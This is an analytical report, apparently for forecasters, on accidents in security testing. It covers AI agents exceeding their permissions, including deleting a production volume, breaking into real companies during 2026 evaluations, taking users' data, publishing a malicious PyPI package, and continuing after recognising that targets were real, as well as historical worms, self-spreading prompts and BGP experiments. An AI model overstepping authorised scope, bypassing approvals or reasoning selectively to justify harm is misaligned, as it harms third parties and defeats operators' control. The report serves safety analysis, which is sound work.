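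In both versions, overly broad permissions were a cause of the incident. Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the two versions differ on whether that choice also counts as a cause. It would if an engineer with the same permissions would probably have found a less destructive fix, but no published evidence shows whether that is so. Amazon has an interest in blaming the user because it sells Kiro, and readers cannot judge the motives of the newspaper's anonymous sources.

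If Amazon is right that anyone with that role could have caused the outage, the record of human accidents with excessive permissions is a good guide to damage by agents and should get a high transfer weight. If agents choose to delete things in situations where people would not, the weight should be lower and the forecast should probably be higher than the human rate.

### What the coding accidents can show

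The PocketOS case is good evidence that an agent may use a credential it happens to find, and may take an irreversible step to get past an obstacle without asking anyone. An agent running a penetration test finds many credentials and meets many obstacles. The case also shows that a person watching the agent may not have time to react, since nine seconds is barely enough to read and understand a command.

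Neither case helps estimate the accident rate. Coding agents have done an enormous amount of work, and nobody has published how often they had similar access and deleted nothing. Newer models may also behave differently from the ones in these cases.

The tasks also differ, because a developer asks a coding agent to change things, whereas a penetration tester usually has to demonstrate access and then stop. An agent clearly told to leave data alone has less reason to delete a volume. However, permissions are harder to limit in a test. PocketOS could in principle have given its agent a token that worked only in staging, but nobody knows in advance which passwords a tester will find. An agent's permissions at the start of a test are therefore a poor guide to the damage it could do by the end.

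### Backups, test copies and approval

A backup limits the loss if it survives the accident. The age of the newest surviving copy determines how much data is lost, and the time needed to restore it determines much of how long the outage lasts. PocketOS lost more data and took longer to recover because its recent backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. IANS advises companies to keep backups where they cannot be altered with the live system's credentials, and to practise restoring them. Backups don't help when an account is locked or a website is overloaded, because the data is intact but people cannot reach it.

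Test copies let testers try dangerous exploits without risking the live service. Rapid7 describes a client whose network had fewer than 100 machines, including one business-critical web server running the outdated Windows 7. Over five years, testers repeatedly reported that they had not tried certain exploits on the server because it was too sensitive. Rapid7's team then noticed that developers used a copy of the server, and the client allowed invasive tests on the copy. It had serious flaws, some of which were easy to find without any exploit that might crash the server.

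That copy was only partly separate from the live network. An administrator had logged in to it, and the testers recovered a password that gave them control of the client's whole network. PocketOS's agent was also working in a copy when it found a token that worked on live data. In both cases a crash in the copy would have been harmless, but a stored credential gave access to the live systems. Owners can remove such credentials before a test, but this makes the test less realistic. In Rapid7's test, the stored password was one of the most important findings.

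Approval steps are the most direct protection against irreversible commands, but they work only if the system refuses to act without approval. PocketOS's agent could ignore its written rule, and Railway's interface had no confirmation step. According to the Financial Times, Amazon required two approvals, but the operator's permissions let the agent bypass that rule. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. IANS recommends basing approval requirements on the damage an action could do, even when the task is routine, as PocketOS's was.

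An approver also needs to know what the command will do. If the agent had asked Crane for permission to delete a staging volume, Crane might have said yes, because the request would have contained the same mistake as the command. Railway has since introduced delayed deletion, which leaves time to reverse a mistake after someone notices its consequences. This delay would probably have helped PocketOS more than a confirmation message.

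Having a tester approve each action is a poor way to prevent lockouts and overloads, because no single login attempt or web request is dangerous on its own. The tester would have to approve thousands of harmless-looking actions and would soon stop reading them. Fixed limits on login attempts per account and requests per second, counted across all agents in the test, work better.

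## How a test reaches the wrong system

A gas utility once hired a security company to run a penetration test on its office network. The testers "carelessly ventured", in Duggan's words, into a part of the network directly connected to the pipeline control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours.

The equipment was evidently fragile, but it would probably have kept running if the testers had stayed on the office network. Of the three accidents in Duggan's guide, this is the only one in which the public lost a service. The guide gives no date or company for any of the three, so they can't help to estimate how often such accidents happen.

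### Wrong lists and unexpected connections

Owners normally set out the scope in a signed document, but the list of addresses in it is sometimes wrong. Testers usually write a range of internet addresses with a slash and a number at the end. A range ending in /24 holds 256 addresses, and one ending in /16 holds 65,536. Someone who types 16 instead of 24 adds 65,280 addresses to the test, many of which may belong to other organisations.

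A correct list of targets can also go out of date. When a customer shuts down a cloud server, the cloud company may give its address to another customer. If the owner drew up the list in March and shut down a server in April, a tester who starts in May may attack someone else's system.

On shared hosting, a test can reach the wrong system even when every address is right. One server may hold the websites of hundreds of small businesses. Each business can authorise a test of its own site, but not of the server or the other sites. A tester who takes control of the server through the client's site has therefore intruded on everyone else who uses it.

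At the gas utility, the problem was a link between two networks. A list of office addresses does not physically stop testers from following a connection out of the office network. If the owner has forgotten the connection, the testers won't learn about it from the list.

Researchers running an experiment may also give a fictional company the name of a real one, or leave a test network connected to the internet when they think it is sealed. Both mistakes happened in 2026, in evaluations run with the testing firm Irregular.

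### The Irregular evaluations

AI companies hire Irregular to measure new models' hacking ability before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organisations during these exercises. The test environment had an open connection to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it.

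According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company realised that the machines were online. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

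The second mistake was using an invented name that matched a real domain. Irregular had designed an exercise about a malicious employee trying to reach a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check invented names against real companies and websites, but they missed this little-known domain. The site there had weak security, so most leading models could easily break into it.

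Anthropic found its cases in late July by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. It first identified three affected organisations. Two had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Human testers who made the same mistake might have left no record that anyone would search.

### Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company

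Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. In four runs it mistook the same real company for its target. Anthropic's later alignment assessment describes in detail the run with the most aggressive actions.

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated application without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live web application. The model noted in its reasoning that this was a real website and decided to check it for a hint or a list of users.

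The agent downloaded the email addresses of all 433 users and noted that they were real people. It then read user data, collected credentials and other secrets, deleted a user account and copied users' chat histories. The attack ended only when the company's server stopped responding, either because someone had blocked the agent or the service had failed.

This intrusion also did accidental damage, since the company lost a user's account. The damage was far smaller than the gas utility's, but the exposure of several hundred people's data was serious in itself. Anthropic called it the most serious impact in its July review.

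The model had not mistaken the site for a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later paused copies of the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation. It answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers offered several explanations, it gave the highest probability, 47% on average, to the explanation that the company was real and had made an arrangement with the organisers, because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

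A human tester might also assume that a site with the client's name belongs to the client, but a careful one would ask before downloading user details from it. When Anthropic replayed key moments, Opus 4.7's reasoning included doubts about ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the replays.

### The model that scanned 9,000 targets

The second case involved an unreleased research model and no shared name. Irregular's environment automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the machine and reached the open internet.

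It first tried to work out whether this internet was real, and after long deliberation wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and decided that the live machines at addresses near its old target were there for other contestants. They belonged to unrelated organisations, as neighbouring addresses in a cloud data centre often do.

The model used exposed credentials and a common database flaw to break into one company's application. It also entered cloud accounts, downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. More than 400 actions after the break-ins began, it identified the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

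Anthropic's July report treated it as a hopeful sign that its newest model had stopped without prompting. The later assessment is more cautious. When researchers replayed the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it had ended would pass 50% after roughly 125 actions. If the model tends to repeat its last decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

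The result was more encouraging in another experiment, where researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay that started around the discovery that the target was gone, the model gave up within four turns.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a configuration error on Anthropic's side. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Anthropic found this case only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts.

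In all three cases, the agent strayed after its assigned task had become difficult or impossible. A human tester whose target disappears can call the client or stop, but these agents had no one to ask and kept looking for a flag.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI (2026) described a case much like the one involving Opus 4.7. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and one of OpenAI's models exploited a basic flaw in the real site, then found and used credentials for it. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

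Meta confirmed its case the next day. It said the Muse Spark model "exploited a security vulnerability" at another company (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026. According to Sabin, it guessed passwords until it got into one, and it got into the other two with credentials it had found in a public repository. The fictional company again shared a real company's name. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google said the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not announce them because, it said, they had caused no harm. It confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

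*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular's spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario. That fits the attacks on the company with the shared name, but Anthropic's other cases happened in different exercises, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The cases all had an open internet connection in common.

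A forecaster should treat these intrusions as largely the result of a common cause. There may also be fewer victims than the companies' separate announcements suggest, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain. Opus 4.7 found suspicious accounts on the site, with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic thinks other AI agents had probably left them there.

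Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three further events, in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation (a test of how a model behaves) that involved a different testing firm, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the research group's website and impersonated staff, but did not access private data. These actions were out of scope but caused no known damage. They happened after Irregular had repaired its own environments, so those repairs had not removed the wider risk. The October events do not show that the same configuration error happened again.

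### How much a written scope helps

A human penetration tester normally has a written scope and someone to ask when something is unclear. According to Anthropic, none of its prompts in the four cases named the permitted systems or limited where the model could look for the flag. Irregular says its instructions included the target's name and internal addresses.

Both accounts could be accurate. An agent given an address knows where to start, but has not been forbidden to go elsewhere. A professional would probably read the address as a limit anyway, because the contract and computer crime law make it one. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

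Its experiments on Opus 4.7 support that view. Researchers replayed the attack with small changes to the text given to the model, then counted how often the model still acted against the real company.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
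| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already knew. Telling the model that it lacked permission made a large difference. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, so the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and perhaps more, because replays of one transcript are not fully independent. The operator's note also had an advantage over a scope written before the test, because the operator could identify the problem as it arose, while the scope has to cover sites that nobody has thought of.

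Instructions about scope also work better when the model has read them recently. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 case with a general reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three turns came in between, and in none without a reminder. The Opus 4.7 and research-model cases showed the same pattern. This is worrying for long tests, since Opus 4.7 reached the real company more than 1,800 actions after reading its instructions. Software could repeat the scope before every action, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether a model would start to disregard a constant reminder.

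A written scope is not enough by itself to keep a test on the right systems. In UK AISI's July evaluation, the prompt named both permitted and forbidden systems, but agents still went out of scope. OpenAI notes, however, that the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

Blocking every network address outside the scope is a stronger safeguard, provided someone tests the block before the agent starts. Such a test would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment. Staff can also monitor where the traffic goes. Irregular says monitoring is hard because an agent in a hacking exercise always looks suspicious, and the real intrusions usually came hundreds of turns into a run. But if the exercise is supposed to have no internet access, any outside connection is a reason to stop it, whatever the agent is doing.

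These measures are harder to apply when an exercise needs internet access to be realistic. In that case, evaluators can at least recheck each invented name before every run, because someone may have registered it since the previous run.

### Was it an ordinary configuration error?

Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Kerns likewise thought the details of the Google case pointed to human error. If they are right, the intrusions belong in the same reference class as the gas utility's accident, and the record of accidents by human testers should be a good guide to how often agents will cause more intrusions.

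The errors in the set-up were certainly ordinary. People chose the name, connected the machines and misunderstood one another. Human testers also go through openings that they should leave alone, as the ones at the gas utility did. But an open connection does not attack anyone. The chance of an intrusion has two parts:

P(intrusion) = P(open path) × P(tester takes it, given that it is open).

The human record helps predict whether a test environment will be left connected to outside systems, at least when similar firms build the environments. It is much less useful for predicting what a model will do with that connection. According to Irregular, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so the open connection was not enough to cause an intrusion. Models that did get out also behaved differently from one another. By Google's account, Gemini stopped when it recognised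 a real company, while Opus 4.7 recognised one and carried on. Some of the variation comes from the exercises, since an agent that finds its flag quickly has no reason to look elsewhere. The replays avoid this problem by holding the situation fixed. In them, a notice about permission cut Opus 4.7's attacks by about two-thirds without any change to the network.

Anthropic has partly withdrawn its first explanation. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements, and attributed the four incidents to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all of them.

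So the configuration error was a necessary but not sufficient cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of tests have an open path to someone else's system. If human testers take it 5% of the time, they intrude in 1 test in 1,000. If agents take it 30% of the time, they intrude in 6 in 1,000. A forecaster who applied the human rate to agents would underestimate intrusions by a factor of six, even though configuration errors were equally common in both groups. Human data should therefore get a high transfer weight for the frequency of open paths and a low one for what the tester does next.

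Checking the network could matter more than the choice of tester. If checking cut the share of tests with an open path from 2% to 0.1%, the agents in this example would intrude in 3 tests in 10,000, fewer than the human testers on unchecked networks. This assumes that agents can't open a path themselves. The OpenAI models in the separate incident that prompted Anthropic's review had no open path, but got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their test environment.

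## Worms and network experiments that spread out of control

A tester who accesses the wrong system by mistake usually harms one organisation. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so it repeats its author's mistake on every machine it reaches. By the time the author notices, most of the copies may be on machines the author can't access. A virus does much the same, but it attaches itself to other programs and spreads when someone runs them.

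### How fast a worm spreads

The simplest model of a worm is

di/dt = K·i·(1 − i).

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, t is time, and di/dt is the rate at which that share grows. K is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per hour. Only a fraction 1 − i of those are still clean, and reaching the others causes no new infections. At first almost every vulnerable machine is clean, so the infected share grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/K hours. A worm that doubles every hour has a K of about 0.69.

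Suppose someone releases such a worm at midnight on one machine in a network with 10,000 vulnerable machines. It infects 100 machines, or 1%, by about 06:40, half by about 13:15 and 90% by about 16:30. Reaching 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to half. If staff first notice the worm when it has infected 1,000 machines, they have a little over three hours before it reaches 5,000.

At the start, each infected machine infects 0.69 others an hour, so the number of infected machines keeps rising unless staff clean them within about 87 minutes of infection, on average.

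Real networks are less uniform than this. A worm often spreads quickly within an organisation but slowly between organisations. The equation also counts infected machines but ignores how many copies run on each, which mattered a great deal in 1988.

### The Xerox worm

The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many of them only tested their own memory at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they used the idle machines for shared computations. Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine. If a segment disappeared, the others loaded a replacement onto a free machine. An idle Alto had to report that it was free and accept a request to restart, so the worms did not break in anywhere. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for writing to disks so that a worm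 could not damage anyone's files.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of machines in the building had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted as it moved between machines. Each machine that received the bad copy crashed, and because the worm was designed to replace any machine it lost, it then moved on to another.

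Some of the computers were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones were still running segments of the worm. Shoch and Hupp had worried about this beforehand and built in an emergency message that would shut down every segment. It worked, but about 100 machines had to be restarted. The harm was modest because the machines had been idle and the worm could not access their disks.

Shoch and Hupp later found other ways for a worm to grow by mistake. If a fault cut the network in two, the segments on each side lost contact with the others and started replacements, so the worm had too many segments when the connection came back. They added more error checks and a separate "worm watcher" program that could shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly, some for weeks and one for over a month.

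### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the early internet on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate. He intended the worm to use little computer time and draw no attention. Nobody had authorised the release, so it was not strictly a security test and should not be counted as a testing accident. It is still good evidence of how a self-spreading program can go wrong when its author wants it to be harmless.

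Extra copies of the worm would slow a machine down, so the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) describes the rule slightly differently, with one copy in seven never checking for others and so becoming "immortal". Spafford thinks this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

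Morris underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. The growth equation shows why this is an easy mistake to make. At the start, almost every attempt lands on a clean machine, so repeat visits are rare. Once the worm is nearly everywhere, each machine receives about K attempts an hour. Even at the slow pace of the example above, that is about 17 attempts a day. If one in seven left a permanent copy, a machine would accumulate about 17 copies in a week. Morris had expected ordinary shutdowns, every week or two, to clear the copies away. The real worm was much faster than the example, and one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell alone in seven and a half hours.

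The check for existing copies was faulty too. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, reverse-engineered the program at MIT and found that several copies arriving within seconds of each other could all survive. A copy that lost the check also did a lot of work before it quit. A machine with many copies attacked others faster, so overload led to more overload. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for the processor on one machine rose to 100 within about an hour, when fewer than 10 was normal for that time of night.

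With a friend at Harvard, Morris tried to stop the worm by arranging an anonymous message that explained how to kill it, but the message sat for 20 hours at a mail relay that was offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had also cut off their email to keep the worm out, which blocked the instructions for removing it. Xerox's emergency stop had worked because the worm's segments were programmed to respond to it, whereas Morris's warning depended on strangers reading their mail on an overloaded network.

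People usually say that the Morris worm infected 6,000 machines. The number comes from a television interview at MIT, in which two officials said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10% to the whole internet, and some wrote "at least" 6,000. GAO's *Internet Computer Virus* (1989) repeats the figure from press accounts and notes that nobody made an official estimate. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, puts the share at one in 20 or more, which would be at least 3,000 machines.

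Infection rates also varied too much between sites to generalize from one campus. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected, while at the University of Pennsylvania, all the machines the worm attacked were immune. The figure of 6,000 is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

GAO found no lasting damage. The worm destroyed no files, and the losses were computer time and the hours staff spent cleaning up. The court put the cost per site at $200 to more than $53,000.

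### Welchia

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, began entering machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the machine. It was set to remove itself the following year. Its author is unknown but apparently meant to help.

Welchia did serious damage by searching for new machines to infect. It pinged large numbers of addresses to see which were in use, and the traffic overloaded networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and the one Air Canada used for check-in. Pings from one scanner rarely disrupt an office network. But if 500 infected machines in a hypothetical company each send 200 pings a second, the network has to carry 100,000 a second. Each copy of Welchia also restarted a machine without letting anyone choose the time.

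Like Morris's worm, Welchia was released without authorisation, so it should not be counted as a test. It shows why using a self-spreading program for repairs is risky, even when the repair works.

### Experiments with viruses

Trials in which nothing escaped are much less famous than the failures above. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports some of the earliest. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a student of computer security, got permission to test a virus on a shared university computer. In each of five attacks the virus gained full control of the system in under an hour, once in under five minutes, but it did no damage. Cohen triggered every infection by hand, recorded where the virus went, encrypted the code so that nobody else could use it, and cleaned the files afterwards.

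In July 1984 Cohen tested another virus on a Univac computer with stricter security. The owners set the machine aside for the experiment, with one terminal and specially created accounts. That virus also worked and did not spread beyond the machine.

These trials are good evidence that careful people can study a virus safely. They are weaker evidence of how a free-running program would behave, because a virus that needs its author's approval before each infection can't grow exponentially. Cohen also had trouble getting permission for more trials. The administrators of the first computer banned all further security experiments once they heard the results, and those at another site refused after months of negotiation. Such caution prevents accidents, but it also leaves fewer trials to count.

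Tom Duff's experiments at Bell Labs were less tightly controlled. In May 1987 Duff placed a small virus on a shared computer to see whether it would spread, and it hardly spread for months. *Experience with Viruses on UNIX Systems* (Duff 1989) describes how he moved it in September to the busiest machine in the department. Within two days it had infected a common program, which the laboratory's automatic update system then sent to 45 other machines. Duff stopped the experiment a week later, when there were 466 infected files on 46 systems.

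Two colleagues were building an especially secure system on one of those machines. The machine had accepted the infected program but not the program Duff sent out to remove the virus. One of them spent a night and a half hunting for what looked like a fault in their own work.

The clean-up did more visible damage than the virus. When Duff sent the removal program to about 50 machines, about 16 of them crashed within minutes. Duff ran it again and crashed another 16, and concluded only after the third attempt that the removal program was to blame. The program triggered an existing bug when it read a particular file. The clean-up took about two weeks, and infected copies remained on backup disks that nobody could erase. When a new outbreak occurred almost a year later, Duff's colleagues blamed the backups.

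Duff wrote a second virus as an example for the article, and it escaped during debugging. It infected about 140 files within an hour. Duff had to stop a shared machine in the middle of a working day and spend three hours cleaning it. Duff considered it lucky that this one never reached the network.

Cohen and Duff were both experts who meant no harm. Unlike Cohen's virus, Duff's could move without its author, on a network whose update system had permission to install programs everywhere. Duff had not planned to use the update system.

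### Routing experiments

A message can also spread a fault without copying any program. The internet consists of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Routers pass these announcements on to their neighbours. An announcement can carry extra information that some routers don't recognise, and those routers are supposed to forward it unchanged. This lets engineers introduce new features gradually, but it also means that experimental announcements reach equipment the experimenters have never seen.

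Researchers at Duke University wanted to use this feature to make routing more secure, so they asked the RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, to make a trial announcement. According to Romijn's *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, the announcement on 27 August 2010 followed the rules, but a bug in some Cisco routers corrupted it before they sent it on. Neighbouring routers detected the error and dropped their connections to the Cisco routers.

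The announcement lasted 27 minutes. At the peak, routes to 1.4% of the internet's address blocks (almost 4,500) were changing more than 100 times in five minutes. Normally fewer than 0.1% are that unstable. About 0.5% of the blocks became unreachable, in addition to the usual number. Most returned to normal about 20 minutes after the experiment.

As a precaution, the RIPE NCC had reviewed the researchers' code and passed the announcement through a second copy of its own routing software to catch any violation of the protocol. The announcement followed the protocol, and a test with the RIPE NCC's own software could not reveal a bug in Cisco's software.

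Engineers disagreed about who was at fault. Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010) quotes a critic who called it foolhardy to experiment on a live network. Most commenters on Romijn's article blamed Cisco, because a router should be able to handle a valid message. The blame matters little to a forecaster, because Cisco's bug caused no outage that morning until the experiment triggered it. Cisco published a warning the same day, and the RIPE NCC promised in *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) to give operators advance notice of such experiments.

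Eight years later, another team prepared an experiment with this history in mind. Its advance notice, *Fwd: BGP Experiment*, mentioned the 2010 accident, listed laboratory tests on several versions of three routing programs, and limited each announcement to 15 minutes. It also reported that collaborators had recently run an equivalent experiment without complaints. The first announcement, on 7 January 2019, still made routers running a program called FRR drop their connections. The team stopped the experiment and told FRR's developers, who released a fix on 9 January, according to MacSurfer.

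Cunha (2019) confirmed in *BGP Experiment* that the team had not tested FRR beforehand. FRR is a descendant of Quagga, which had passed the team's tests, so testing a close relative was not enough. The team postponed the next announcement to 23 January to give operators time to update. That announcement also caused disruption, evidently because some operators had not updated, and the team cancelled the experiment.

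Advance notice and a quick stop limited the damage in 2019, but neither could show which untested program would fail. A published fix also doesn't protect other people's routers until their operators install it.

### Counting the experiments that stayed contained

The table leaves out the Morris and Welchia worms, which nobody had authorised. Duff had informal permission at best, since the users whose directories received the virus did not know about it.

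| Experiments | How much they ran | Accidental damage |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox worms, around 1980 | Several worms, some for weeks, on up to 120 machines | About 100 crashed machines on one night |
| Cohen's viruses, 1983–84 | Five attacks on a shared computer, one trial on a dedicated one | None reported |
| Duff's viruses, 1987–89 | One spread across 46 systems, one accidental release | Repeated crashes in the clean-up, one machine stopped for hours |
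| RIPE NCC's regular test announcements, from 2002 | Announcements at fixed times for eight years before the 2010 accident | None mentioned by Romijn |
| RIPE NCC and Duke, 2010 | One announcement | About 30 minutes of disruption |
| Cunha's team, 2019 | Announcements on two days | Dropped connections on both |

The regular test announcements have ordinary content, and there are so many of them that counting them would make routing experiments look almost perfectly safe. The 2010 and 2019 experiments used information that routers had rarely or never seen, and both caused trouble. A forecaster estimating the risk of an unusual announcement should start from those two experiments and the collaborators' uneventful trial, although three cases are too few for a precise rate.

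Some contained trials are missing from the published record because nobody thought them worth an article of their own. During the 1988 crisis, Eichin and Rochlis's team ran the Morris worm on a small test network to watch what it did. They didn't isolate the network completely, because their machines needed outside services, but separated it with a filtering device. They report no escape. Antivirus companies run such tests routinely. The published record therefore makes experiments with self-spreading programs look more dangerous than they are, at least for people with a proper laboratory.

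The size of the accidents is harder to estimate than their number. Losses from self-spreading programs are heavy-tailed, meaning a few cases account for most of the harm, so a short run of harmless trials is weak evidence about how bad the worst case could be.

### Could AI agents start something similar?

AI agents can spread instructions without copying any program, because they act on text. An agent may read an email, treat part of it as an instruction and write to another agent, which does the same. Researchers use the term "self-spreading prompt" for a text that gets an AI system to do something unwanted and to pass the text on.

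In 2024 Ben Nassi and two colleagues demonstrated a worm in a laboratory with email assistants built on several companies' models. The assistants included the worm's text in their replies, and it then affected the assistants that received them. The same year Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, each talking to one partner per round. They found that a single doctored image in one agent's memory could spread to almost all of the agents within a few dozen rounds. The number affected can at most double each round, so reaching a million agents would take at least 20 rounds. The image therefore spread at close to the maximum speed for much of that time.

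Both teams designed their material to spread, so these results show that such spread is possible but don't measure how often an agent would start an outbreak by accident. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may resist such text better. The known intrusions from security evaluations did not multiply like this. The software package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on outside machines but did not copy itself.

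An accidental outbreak would probably look more like Duff's. An agent might write a self-copying program for a test and run it on a machine it wrongly believes is isolated, the same mistake people made about the network connection in the Irregular evaluations. Or it might put a faulty instruction in a file that other agents read and copy into their own notes. Either could spread far through a channel nobody had considered, as Duff's virus did through the update system.

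Two features of agents could make an outbreak faster than one caused by people. First, a company's agents may all use the same model, so text that infects one will probably infect the rest. The 1988 worm could run on only two families of computer, which left much of the internet immune. Second, agents can read and answer messages in seconds. If the infected share doubled every minute instead of every hour, the worm in the earlier example would go from 1% of the machines to half of them in under seven minutes, leaving people little time to respond.

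Using the same model can also make the agents easier to stop. If one company hosts the model, it can cut off all the agents at once, much as Shoch and Hupp stopped their worm with a single message. It can also change the model so that the text no longer works. Neither measure affects agents that run a downloaded model on their owners' machines, and cutting off the model does not stop an ordinary worm that an agent has already released.

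The Xerox experience suggests a better precaution, which is to have separate software limit the number of copies. A testing firm can use such software to count the running agents, programs and outgoing messages, and to shut everything down if a count exceeds a fixed number. The limit should not depend on the agents' own judgment, because the 1988 worm's check on its number of copies was one of the parts that failed.

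The human record deserves a high transfer weight for what happens once copying has begun, because copies multiply in the same way whoever starts them, but a low weight for how often agents would start copying. Morris and Welchia's creator released their worms on purpose, and the experimenters at Xerox and Bell Labs deliberately built programs that spread. An agent might start copying only as a means to some other goal, and no human experiment measures how often that would happen.

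## When an agent continues despite signs of real harm

Unlike a worm, which keeps doing harm after its release without anyone making another decision, an AI agent chooses each action, so it has many chances to notice that something is wrong and stop. In several evaluations in 2026, agents continued despite strong evidence that their targets were real or off limits, which has no close parallel in the record of accidental damage from human security testing.

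### The Mythos 5 package

In one of Irregular's exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company. A document in the exercise led it to expect that the target would install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that most Python programmers use. The model decided to publish a harmful package there for the target to install. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it reached the real registry.

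The model spent most of the session trying to get an account. It looked for an email address, then for a phone number to register one, then for money to pay for the number. It published the package after about 1,400 actions. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had put in this much effort would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

The package was public for just under an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

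The harm could have been worse, since an ordinary programmer who installed the package would not have isolated it. A forecaster should still count the case as one accident, because all 15 installations followed from one decision.

The model had considered the danger much earlier. After about 80 actions, it noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet. It next wrote that publishing to the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the clocks showed 2026. That date was correct, but it can look fake to a model whose training data ends earlier. The model never seriously reconsidered whether it was in a simulation. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

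### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic blamed an operational failure, and in September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, Anthropic took each response that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed it to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

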